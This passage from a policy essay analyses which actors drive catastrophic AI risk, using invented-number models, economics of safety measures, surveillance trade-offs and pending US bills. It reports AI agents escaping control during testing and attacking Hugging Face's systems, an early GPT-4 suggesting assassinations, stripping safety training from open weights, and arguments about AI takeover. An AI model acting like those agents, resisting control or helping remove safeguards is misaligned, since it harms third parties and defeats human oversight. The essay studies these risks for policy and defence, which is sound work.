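Amodei's argument also assumes that the problem of AI systems going rogue has been solved, so the AI does what its user wants. A person who wanted to release an uncontrolled AI would need even less skill and patience than one who wanted help with an attack, because they would not need to direct it. But they would need a much more capable AI, one that could cause a catastrophe without a competent human's help.

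### How far ahead are the defenders?

Careful developers and governments get stronger models first. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, and AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. When GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, it was probably the best open-weight model for hacking, but CAISI judged it "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Defenders also have far more computing power. In three months Anthropic spent about 10,000 times what a group with $1 million could, though it spent very little of that on protecting other people.

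Open-weight models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Ball leans towards Delangue's view and finds it plausible that people should want more open-weight models to defend themselves against independent agents.

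The Firefox attacks support Papadatos's argument. Firefox's developers had used their lead as defenders should, by finding the weaknesses and writing fixes. GLM-5.3 then used the fixes to work out where to attack, and users were exposed until the update arrived. Better models would not have shortened that delay much.

The lead helps defenders more in some fields than in others. Amodei thinks defenders have at least some hope of keeping up with AI-assisted hacking if they invest enough. He is less hopeful about biology, where a disease spreads by itself while detection, vaccines and treatment take time to organise.

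It is also unclear whether closed models' constant lead is enough. If an AI is dangerous only when it is stronger than the systems defending against it, one that is always half a year behind may never become a serious threat. But some abilities may be dangerous whatever defenders have, and for those the lead only delays access. If the best closed model gained such an ability in January and developers kept publishing at the present pace, an open-weight model would probably have it by August, and a version for home computers might follow by the next January.

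## How much of the weakest-link problem could each kind of actor drive?

As long as only a few organisations can build a dangerous AI, reckless developers probably account for most of the risk from careless or hostile actors. If such an AI became easy to obtain, a small number of destructive people could account for more of that risk, although the number of careless people with access would grow too. The balance depends heavily on how likely a destructive group is to get hold of an AI that could cause a catastrophe, which nobody knows.

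### When the lowest contribution sets the result

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the weakest-link rule with a city wall of varying height, where the defence is only as good as the lowest point.

People often free ride on public goods, leaving others to provide them. Hirshleifer showed that this problem is much milder under the weakest-link rule, because nobody else can make up for a missing contribution. It is worst under the opposite rule, best shot, where only the largest contribution counts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions on volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and strongly confirmed them.

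But the hopeful result assumes that everyone wants the system to be reliable. Varian finds that the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how reliable it is. Identical participants can settle on the level of effort that is best for the group, however many there are. If their costs differ, reliability falls as more people join, because each newcomer might be the one who finds the effort least worthwhile.

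AI developers differ a great deal in their ratio of benefit to cost from taking care. It is low for a developer that would bear little of the harm from a disaster, and negative for someone who hopes for the disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that AI companies will take much less care than would be efficient, because a company that cuts corners can leave its competitors with most of the cost.

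The weakest-link rule describes misuse of commercial AI fairly well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind research plan, points out that if one developer adds safeguards and others don't, an adversary can switch to a less secure system. But that system has to be capable enough for the adversary's purpose.

Accidents fit the weakest-link rule less well. If others can contain an escaped AI, the strongest defence might matter most, which is closer to the best-shot rule. That would limit the damage one careless developer could do, but it would also tempt each company and government to leave defence to others.

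Society can also raise the lowest contribution to safety. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* notes that drug companies compete hard without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, possibly because of market forces, regulation and legal liability. These pressures work on companies that want to stay in business, but they would have much less effect on a group that expects the world to end.

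### The apocalyptic residual

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output lasting over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

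Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found a way to make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would have failed, because other physicists would have made the same discovery. Soon any inventive science student could have destroyed a city, and if a few hundred people around the world had each done so, civilisation might not have survived.

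Bostrom's apocalyptic residual is the set of actors who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He suggests motives such as ideological hatred, revenge, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and could not be deterred by punishment. In a world of eight billion, that would be over 8,000 people.

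The more damage a single attack can do, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilisation. Suppose five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a disease that killed billions, one success would be enough to destroy civilisation, and Bostrom expects that this would probably happen within a few years.

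He also argues that halving the residual would cut this kind of risk by only about 5 to 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If that number is equally likely to fall in any of four tenfold steps, such as those from one attacker to 10,000, halving the number of attackers prevents disaster in only about 7.5% of cases. This is because halving is about 0.3 of a tenfold step (10 to the power of 0.3 is about 2), and 0.3/4 is 7.5%. In the other cases, there were already too few attackers to cause disaster, or there are still enough.

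Reckless developers belong elsewhere in Bostrom's scheme, among the dangers that arise when powerful actors have ordinary reasons to take a terrible risk, or when people make honest mistakes. To illustrate the first, he imagines that the leaders of the Manhattan Project had learned of a 1% chance that their atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They might have tested it anyway, for fear that Hitler would get a bomb first. The Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 is an example of the second. American scientists calculated that it would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had not expected one form of lithium to contribute.

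Bostrom points out that it would not be very alarming for a handful of actors to be able to launch a nuclear first strike if only one in a million such actors would do it. It would be alarming if ordinary motives, such as fear of a rival, favoured launching. Similarly, rare motives matter little when few people can build a dangerous AI, but ordinary recklessness could matter a great deal.

### Is destruction getting easier?

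The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. Sandberg reckons that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

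Aum Shinrikyo's poor results, despite its money and scientists, are consistent with this. But the lack of a steady trend is weak evidence against the sudden jump Bostrom describes. Sandberg's explanation also depends on the need for large teams, and AI agents could increasingly do a team's work.

Hanson's second objection is that "bad cases make bad law". Policies designed around unlikely extremes may turn out badly, and it is hard to weigh an extreme disaster that more government might prevent against one it might cause.

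In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) proposes a rough opposite of that hypothesis, the Friendly World Hypothesis. Under it, technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governments become no stronger. He thinks many arguments about existential risk stem from a basic disagreement over which hypothesis is true.

Nielsen's "recipes for ruin" are simple, easily executed and immensely destructive methods that governments could hardly control. Whether any exist depends on the defences of their targets as well as on the laws of physics. A germ that causes a pandemic in one population might do little in another whose immune systems can fight it. Similarly, the damage an escaped AI could do would depend on the defences of the computers it attacked.

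The astronomer Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the membership of the apocalyptic residual changes, as that of the richest 1% does, so it shouldn't be treated as a fixed list of people. He suggests that totalitarianism drives people into it. If so, the mass surveillance that Bostrom considers as a defence could create more of the people it is meant to stop. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. Aum's turn against the public after its election defeat suggests that real groups can join the residual quickly, though a novel is not evidence of how often people do.

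Ćirković also thinks that even the easiest methods of destruction would probably need some minimum number of people working together. That would be a large obstacle, because even if one person in a million shared the motive, five such people would have to find and trust one another without alerting anyone else.

### A simple model

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) estimates how long civilisations last by multiplying the number of people or groups able to end one by the yearly chance that each will do so. If a million people had the ability and each had a one in a billion chance of using it in a given year, the expected rate would be one catastrophe every thousand years. One can calculate the rate separately for each kind of actor and add the rates.

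To compare kinds of actor, it helps to separate getting a dangerous AI from causing a catastrophe with it. For each class of actor, over some fixed period such as a decade:

expected catastrophes = number of actors × chance that each obtains a dangerous AI × chance of catastrophe if it does

Here, a dangerous AI is one that could devastate civilisation in Bostrom's sense, whether by escaping or by doing what its operator wants. All the numbers in the table are invented.

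| Class | Actors | Chance of access | Chance of catastrophe with access | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless developers | 10 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Destructive groups, if access is hard | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Destructive groups, if access is easier | 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When access is hard, the destructive groups account for about 5% of the total, even though there are ten times as many of them and each would be far more dangerous with the same AI. If their chance of access rises to 1%, they account for about 83%. The two classes contribute equally when that chance is 0.2%.

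On average, five reckless developers have a dangerous AI, compared with 0.01 destructive groups when access is hard and one when it is easier. A destructive group with a dangerous AI is 25 times as likely to cause a catastrophe as a reckless developer with one (0.5 against 0.02). Reckless developers therefore contribute more of the risk as long as they outnumber destructive groups by more than 25 to 1 among actors with a dangerous AI.

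The table doesn't account for the fact that wider access would also increase the number of careless actors. If there were 50 reckless developers instead of ten, they would contribute 0.5, and the two classes would be equal again even with easier access. If almost anyone could run a dangerous AI, careless people might outnumber destructive ones by thousands to one.

Reckless actors might cause most of the risk, depending on how easily an AI could cause a catastrophe that nobody intended. Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would be dangerous mainly if hostile people had them, because a bomb rarely goes off just because its owner is careless. But an AI agent can start doing something harmful by itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

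The number of destructive actors also depends on whether one person can cause a catastrophe or it takes a group. If Bostrom's 8,000 people could each act alone, even with hard access they would contribute 8,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5, or 0.4, four times as much as the reckless developers. If it takes a group, as Ćirković expects, most of that contribution would disappear.

### Ownerless agents, successionists and chaos-seekers

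People who build agents that answer to no one don't want a catastrophe, so they are less likely to cause one than a destructive group with the same AI. But they plan to give up control, so they may be more likely to cause one than a developer that is trying to keep control. Some of them also have money and technical skill, so they have a better chance of access than most apocalyptic groups.

Suppose there are 50 such builders, each with ten times a destructive group's chance of access and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if they get it. When access is hard, they contribute 50 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.0025, about 2% of the total for all three classes. When access is easier, they contribute 0.25, or 29%, and the destructive groups' share falls from 83% to 59%. With these invented numbers, the builders' contribution grows with access as fast as the destructive groups' contribution does.

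The calculation leaves out copying. A builder might release a thousand agents, or one that copies itself. If each agent had its own chance of causing serious harm, the 5% figure would be too low. But the first agents of this kind would probably run on weak models, so people could see what they do before anyone released a more dangerous one.

Successionists matter most if they run or work for a leading developer, where access is already likely. If one of the ten reckless developers considered an AI takeover acceptable and so ran a 20% risk of catastrophe instead of 2%, it alone would contribute 0.1, more than the other nine together.

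Many survey respondents are chaos-seekers, but very few of them act on it, and fewer still could finish a long technical project. They would add little to the weakest-link problem unless a dangerous AI became so easy to use that someone could start it on a passing impulse.

### One catastrophe or many

The chance of at least one catastrophe is usually more important than the expected number, because civilisation may not survive the first. If all the actors succeed or fail independently, the ten reckless developers in the table have a 9.6% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and the hundred destructive groups have a 39% chance with easier access.

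But independence, which *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* also assumes, is doubtful. Reckless developers may share the same mistakes, as in the unilateralist's curse. In the extreme case, where all ten developers fail together or not at all, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 9.6% to 1%, though the expected number of catastrophes is unchanged. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, cites a warning that agents partly built from the same components could share vulnerabilities and fail in the same ways. It found only six papers that connected the two fields on the safety of many AI systems together.

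Destructive groups' access is probably even more closely linked, because the easiest way for them to get a dangerous AI is to wait for someone to publish one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a developer publishes a dangerous AI, in which case all hundred groups obtain it. Each group still has a 1% chance of access, and the expected number of catastrophes is still 0.5. But the chance of at least one catastrophe is now only about 1%, because the groups can't cause any unless the AI is published. The 83% figure therefore greatly overstates the groups' importance in this case, and the reckless developers would be the larger danger if they fail independently.

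If someone did publish such an AI, however, catastrophe would be nearly certain. Even if each of the hundred groups had a 1% chance of causing one, instead of 50%, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63%. At 50%, halving the number of groups would make almost no difference, as Bostrom argues. The destructive groups would contribute more of the risk than the reckless developers once the chance of publication exceeded about 10%. A chance that high is plausible given how quickly open-weight models have followed closed ones, although developers might become more cautious about publishing as models became more dangerous.

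The model also assumes that actors don't affect each other's behaviour, so it leaves out the pressure of a race. In the table, each reckless developer adds 0.01 expected catastrophes. If competition from one of them led five careful developers with dangerous AI to raise their own risk from 0.1% to 0.5%, that would add another 0.02. A secretive apocalyptic group would not put this pressure on other developers.

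### Defence and warning signs

Good defences would reduce the total risk, and they would change each actor's share if they worked better against some actors than others. Destructive groups would probably have older models than the defenders. If defenders could stop nine out of ten of the catastrophes these groups would otherwise cause, the groups' contribution with easier access would fall from 0.5 to 0.05, and their share from 83% to 33%. A reckless developer at the frontier, however, could lose control of the world's most capable AI, and nobody would have a stronger system to contain it.

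Determined attackers are also hard to discourage. In a brief sketch of a contest between an attacker and a defender, Varian finds that the attacker gives up if the defender's costs are lower relative to what each side has at stake. If the attacker's are lower, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can. People willing to die for a cause value success very highly, so they are less likely to give up. Aum's years of failed attacks suggest that incompetence can limit such people even when they aren't discouraged.

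The model counts only catastrophes, so it leaves out smaller disasters. Many moderate attacks could together be devastating, as in the easy nukes example. Smaller disasters could also serve as warnings. A developer that wants control has good reason to change its methods after losing control once, and OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face. Such changes should lower the later risk from reckless developers, as long as their first serious failure is survivable.

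Warnings are less useful against people who welcome the harm. Police could respond to an early attack, but the Japanese police largely failed to do so with Aum. Bostrom also expects people in the apocalyptic residual to be more likely to use a weapon once someone has shown what it can do. A failed release of a dangerous AI might therefore make reckless developers more careful but give destructive people the idea of releasing one themselves.

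### Which inputs have evidence behind them?

We have the best evidence on how many developers could build a dangerous AI, since only a few companies and governments can afford to train a frontier model. How many of them are reckless is a matter of judgment. Amodei writes that some AI companies have been disturbingly negligent about the sexualisation of children in today's models, which makes him doubt that they will deal with the danger of AI acting on its own. His inference is reasonable, but he runs a competing company. The agents that escaped during testing in 2026 show that capable developers can lose control, though none of those cases came close to a catastrophe. The 2% in the table is therefore not based on any measurement.

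The figure of 100 destructive groups is a guess. RISE and Aum show that such groups exist, but the historical record contains too few of them to give a reliable rate. Bostrom cites no survey or count of cases for his estimate of one in a million, which would be about 8,000 people worldwide, and researchers who surveyed chaos-seekers have not asked the right question. Kallenborn and Ackerman said only that at least a handful of people almost certainly want humanity gone, and 8,000 is about a thousand times a handful.

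Researchers have measured how many months open-weight models trail closed ones, which helps predict how soon a dangerous ability might spread after a closed model gains it. But no published model seems able to devastate civilisation by itself, so both chances of access in the table are guesses about a system that does not yet exist. There is even less evidence about what a destructive group would do with such a system. Aum's incompetence suggests that 50% is too high, but an operator might need little competence to use a very capable AI.

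These uncertainties multiply. If access is hard, and the estimates of the number of destructive groups, their chance of access, and their chance of causing a catastrophe once they have it are all three times too high, these groups' share of the total would fall from 5% to about 0.2%. If the first two estimates were instead three times too low, and any group with access was certain to cause a catastrophe, their share would be 47%.

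## What would cheaper safety methods change, and what would they leave untouched?

Cheaper safety methods would mainly change the behavior of developers who already see the risk but find protection too expensive. They would have much less effect on developers who think the risk is tiny, and none on people who don't want control at all. They could also help people who want to do harm with AI, because terrorists need reliable tools as much as companies do.

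### What a lower price does for each kind of actor

Suppose a safety measure cuts the risk of losing control from 4% to 2%, and its cost to a developer falls from 5 to 1. With the stakes used earlier (a gain of 10 and a loss of 90), the measure is worth 2 to a self-interested developer that estimates the risk correctly, but only 0.05 to one that puts the risk at 0.1%.

| Actor | Value of the measure to them | At a cost of 5 | At a cost of 1 | What else could persuade them |
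|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested developer that sees the risk | 2 | Refuses | Adopts | A larger share of the losses |
| Developer that thinks the risk is tiny | 0.05 | Refuses | Refuses | Evidence of danger, or a better product |
| Fatalist who thinks nothing will help | 0 | Refuses | Refuses | Evidence that the measure works, or a better product |
| Someone who doesn't care about control | 0 | Refuses | Refuses | A better product |
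| Someone who wants AI uncontrolled | Below 0 | Refuses | Refuses | Nothing |

A safety measure that improves the product can leave a developer better off overall, so the developer may adopt it without believing in the danger. Such measures are common, because an AI that does what its developer intends is more useful. But companies already have good reason to pay for them, so Guest and colleagues advise governments and charitable foundations to support work that reduces large-scale risks most relative to how much it improves usefulness. That advice is sensible, but these are the methods that a developer who dismisses the risk will ignore, unless they cost almost nothing or somebody requires them.

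If a safety measure is built into a model, someone who doesn't care about control will probably leave it in place, because removing it takes effort, but someone who wants an uncontrolled AI will remove it if they can. Guest and colleagues cite 2023 research finding that a person with a model's weights could strip out most of its safety training with a few hundred dollars and a consumer-grade computer.

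In the earlier comparison of actors, which used invented numbers, ten reckless developers contributed 0.1 expected catastrophes. If a lower price led six of them to adopt a safety measure that halved their risk, the ten would contribute 0.07. The total for reckless developers and destructive groups would then fall from 0.105 to 0.075 (29%) if dangerous AI was hard to obtain, but only from 0.6 to 0.57 (5%) if it was easier to obtain.

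### The bad principal problem

Guest and colleagues explain that when an AI's principal, the person or organisation it works for, wants to do harm, better alignment makes the AI more useful for that purpose and less likely to hurt the principal by accident. A dictator who feared losing control of an AI, for example, might hesitate to use it for mass surveillance, and a cheap and effective safety method would remove that hesitation.

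The principal of a commercial AI service, in this sense, is the company and not its customers, so a model that is better aligned with the company will refuse more of its customers' dangerous requests. An early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible, shows what can happen when a model serves only the user. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named some of them. OpenAI trained the model further to make it less harmful before releasing it.

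Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to follow their instructions. A group like Aum Shinrikyo, which would probably have wanted a controllable AI, could then benefit from research meant to prevent accidents.

How much a terrorist would benefit from cheaper safety methods depends on the method. Companies already work hard to make their models follow instructions, so a terrorist who downloads one gets much of that obedience without extra work. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not help the terrorist. The methods most likely to help are those that let whoever holds a model give it precise new aims.

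### Does preventing accidents make misuse easier?

*Misalignment or misuse* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that there is probably a trade-off between the dangers of misalignment and misuse. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. An aligned one would give the people directing it enough power to subjugate everyone else.

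In an earlier paper, Simon Friederich defined a completely aligned AGI as one that tries to do whatever its operators want, including dominate other people, so the second danger follows from the definition. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that developers could align an AGI with the interests of everyone. Partial alignment might also be enough to prevent a takeover without making the AGI obey every order. Or developers could align it with people's current goals but not with later changes to those goals, which would make it harder to direct through a long plan. A very capable AGI that was determined to resist misuse might usually succeed.

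They still think the trade-off is likely in practice because of how current techniques work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer, whether their preferences are good or bad. Anthropic researchers acknowledged that constitutional AI, a variant in which an AI gives the feedback, could also make it easier to train "pernicious systems". Even a willingness to accept correction has this drawback, since a thief could "correct" a stolen AI to serve new aims.

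Some philosophers doubt the other half of the trade-off, the risk that a misaligned AI would take over. Sharadin argued in 2024 that extreme power may not serve an AI's goals any better than moderate power, and that trying to disempower humanity would have drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that these drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior AGI, and that an open-ended goal, such as maximising pleasure, can always use more resources. They consider the argument that AI would take over credible but not established. If Sharadin is right, alignment prevents less harm than its supporters think, and any help it gives to malicious people is harder to justify.

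None of this is a reason to abandon alignment, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say, because whether cheaper safety methods help overall depends on the size of each effect. In the earlier example, the cheaper measure prevented 0.03 expected catastrophes. Suppose it also made destructive groups more effective. If these groups could obtain dangerous AI fairly easily, the measure would do more harm than good once it raised their chance of causing a catastrophe with that AI from 50% to more than 53%. If access was hard, raising their chance all the way to 100% would add only 0.005 expected catastrophes. Keeping dangerous AI away from destructive groups therefore makes cheap safety methods much more likely to do more good than harm.

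Some research may avoid the trade-off between preventing accidents and preventing misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour work on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it. They also want alignment papers to briefly assess how malicious people could use the technique. They are most hopeful about social measures, such as slowing races between developers, because these can reduce accidents without making misuse easier.

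### Remedies for reckless developers

Liability makes a developer bear more of the harm it causes. If the threat of lawsuits raised the developer's possible loss from 90 to 490, its total stake would be 500. Cutting the risk from 4% to 2% would then be worth 10, so the developer would adopt the measure even at the old cost of 5. But a developer that put the risk at 0.1% would value halving it at only 0.25, and would still reject the measure at a cost of 1.

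Evidence works better on that developer. If outside testers convinced it that the risk was really 4%, it would value the measure at 2 and adopt it at the lower price without any new liability. Liability therefore suits developers that ignore other people's losses, and testing suits those that misjudge the danger. Liability is also limited, since a company can't pay more than it owns, and after the worst catastrophes there might be nobody left to sue.

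Guest and colleagues recommend outside auditors partly because they have less incentive than the developer to conclude that a system is safe. Developers can also learn from each other's failures if companies publish them, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Licensing can work even if the developer disagrees about the risk, but the regulator has to be competent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal to make developers pass government checks before releasing a model. It warns that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI, the US testing agency, had the staff and tools to keep up. It also suggests that, because there are about five frontier developers, the government might test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors would.

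Guest and colleagues also mention a "windfall clause", under which developers would share out profits above some very high level. If the clause cut the developer's gain from 10 to 5, the highest risk it would accept would fall from 10% to about 5%.

If these remedies are voluntary, the companies that need them most will probably not adopt them. In September 2026 a coalition asked the US Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. Senator Adam Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also called for a law requiring independent monitors at every company.

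### Remedies for people who reject control

Liability or a worrying test result will not change the mind of someone who would welcome the loss of control, and Bostrom doubts that punishment would deter the most destructive people. The remaining options are to keep these people away from dangerous AI and to limit what they can do with it.

Governments could license large computing clusters and deny access to groups that are likely to be malicious. Guest and colleagues expect it to be more important to keep such groups from getting the weights of models that others have built, through better security and limits on publication. The low cost of running and altering a finished model supports this view. Limits on computing can still prevent a group from training a frontier model, but they can't stop it from using a model that already runs on a home computer.

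Screening is most useful while few people can use a dangerous technology. Bostrom suggests closer checks on applicants to some biological laboratories, which could give a few years to prepare other defences. AI companies could similarly check staff who can copy a model or switch off its monitors. Screening people for successionist beliefs would be harder to defend, since those beliefs are legal and no documented case connects them with sabotage. Requiring two people to approve any change to an important safeguard would protect against insiders regardless of their beliefs.

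Police can also act before a group becomes capable of a catastrophe. Following up Aum's early murders and its neighbours' complaints would have required more police effort, but no mass surveillance powers.

Some defences work even after a dangerous AI is loose. They include software repairs and protective technologies such as disease outbreak monitoring, which Bostrom wants to speed up. They are especially valuable because they do not depend on working out who is dangerous. They would help against a reckless developer's accident as well as a deliberate attack.

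Ćirković proposes starting earlier, with a map of possible technologies that would show researchers which lines of work to avoid. But the map could also guide people who wanted to cause a disaster. He also recommends deradicalising people, which he thinks could at least buy time.

### Identities for AI agents

Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, proposes giving each agent a permanent identifier, like an American's Social Security number, to deal with people who release agents that answer to nobody. Businesses could use it to trace an agent's actions to the person it worked for, or to see that it had no owner. They could refuse to deal with an ownerless agent that committed crimes, and its assets could be frozen, while law-abiding agents could keep working.

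Ball would also bar ownerless agents by default from activities such as buying houses or operating construction equipment. People could still post anonymously on social media, but they would have to identify themselves to rent large amounts of computing power.

One version of the proposal would punish a whole family of models for the crimes of its members. Ball expects AI agents to do most AI research within a few years and thinks this threat would give them a reason to align their successors well. That assumes they would care what happened to other agents, which is far from certain.

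Identities would hinder an agent that needed to rent servers and sell its work openly. They would be less effective against an agent that made its money from crime, used stolen identities or found a computing provider that did not check identities. They would not stop anyone from releasing an agent. Ball admits that nobody is close to building an identity system for agents and doubts that Americans would trust their government to run it. He suggests that a start-up or non-profit might do better, with government as a partner.

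### Where the US bills stand

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The last column of the table is an inference from these provisions.

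| Bill | Main differences | Whom it would reach best |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, liability, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Leading developers that ignore other people's losses or misjudge the risk, including with unreleased models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent testers, with government approval required before release | Leading developers about to release a risky model |
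| FRONTIER Act | Independent testers, but no binding federal safety standards | Leading developers that would respond to evidence |

The SAFE AI Act best fits what went wrong at OpenAI. It would require tests before a company used a model internally, and OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as that attack. Its requirement for meaningful human oversight could also restrain a successionist who ran a leading company. But the bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

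Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). This is the most direct answer to a developer who would rather not have an off switch. However, a developer cannot shut down other people's copies of a model once it has published the weights.

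Small groups would mostly escape these laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act. ArcaMax reports that the draft's main requirements covered developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Such a threshold spares small companies from costly rules, but it would also exempt an apocalyptic group or a programmer releasing independent agents. The bills could affect such people indirectly by stopping an American company from publishing a dangerous model, though they could not stop a Chinese company such as Moonshot.

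Some outside checks may begin sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

### Surveillance and civil liberties

Bostrom thinks that if a single person could destroy a city, governments would need to stop almost everyone who tried. To show what this might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

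Bostrom does not recommend building the system now, and he lists its dangers. It could protect a despot from rebellion, let a majority persecute unpopular ways of life and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He argues for preparing early because the system would take years to build, while a new danger might leave only days to respond. A government could build it and leave it mostly unused, but a later government might not show the same restraint.

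Trying to identify dangerous people in advance would also flag an enormous number of innocent people. Suppose 8,000 of the world's eight billion people belong to the apocalyptic residual, and a test identifies 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. The test would flag about 80 million innocent people, or roughly 10,000 for every dangerous one.

Even Ćirković, who fears that surveillance would radicalise more people, accepts that something like the Panopticon could prove necessary if we are unlucky.

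While frontier AI models remain expensive to train, governments can watch the few companies that train them, which is less intrusive than watching everyone who owns a computer. This protection weakens whenever someone publishes or steals a dangerous model. To find a person running one at home, the police might have to see what people are doing on their own computers.

### Concentrated power and open models

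Restricting access to AI leaves more power with those who keep access. Guest and colleagues acknowledge this concern about limits on computing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat it as part of the misuse problem, because a small group with the only aligned AGI could dominate everyone else. Limits that keep AI from a hundred dangerous groups could therefore make one bad government or company more dangerous. As a partial safeguard, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want companies to publish enough about their training for outsiders to judge whose interests their models serve.

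Open-weight models spread that power more widely and let researchers with little money study safety themselves. They can also help with defence, though probably more against hacking than disease. Ball adds that banning them would not prevent self-sovereign agents.

One compromise is to let the public use a powerful model only through its developer's website, where the developer's safeguards still apply. But users would still depend on the company, which many supporters of open models want to avoid. Governments could instead allow publication by default and hold back only models with dangerous abilities that defenders can't yet counter. Testers would have to find those abilities before publication.
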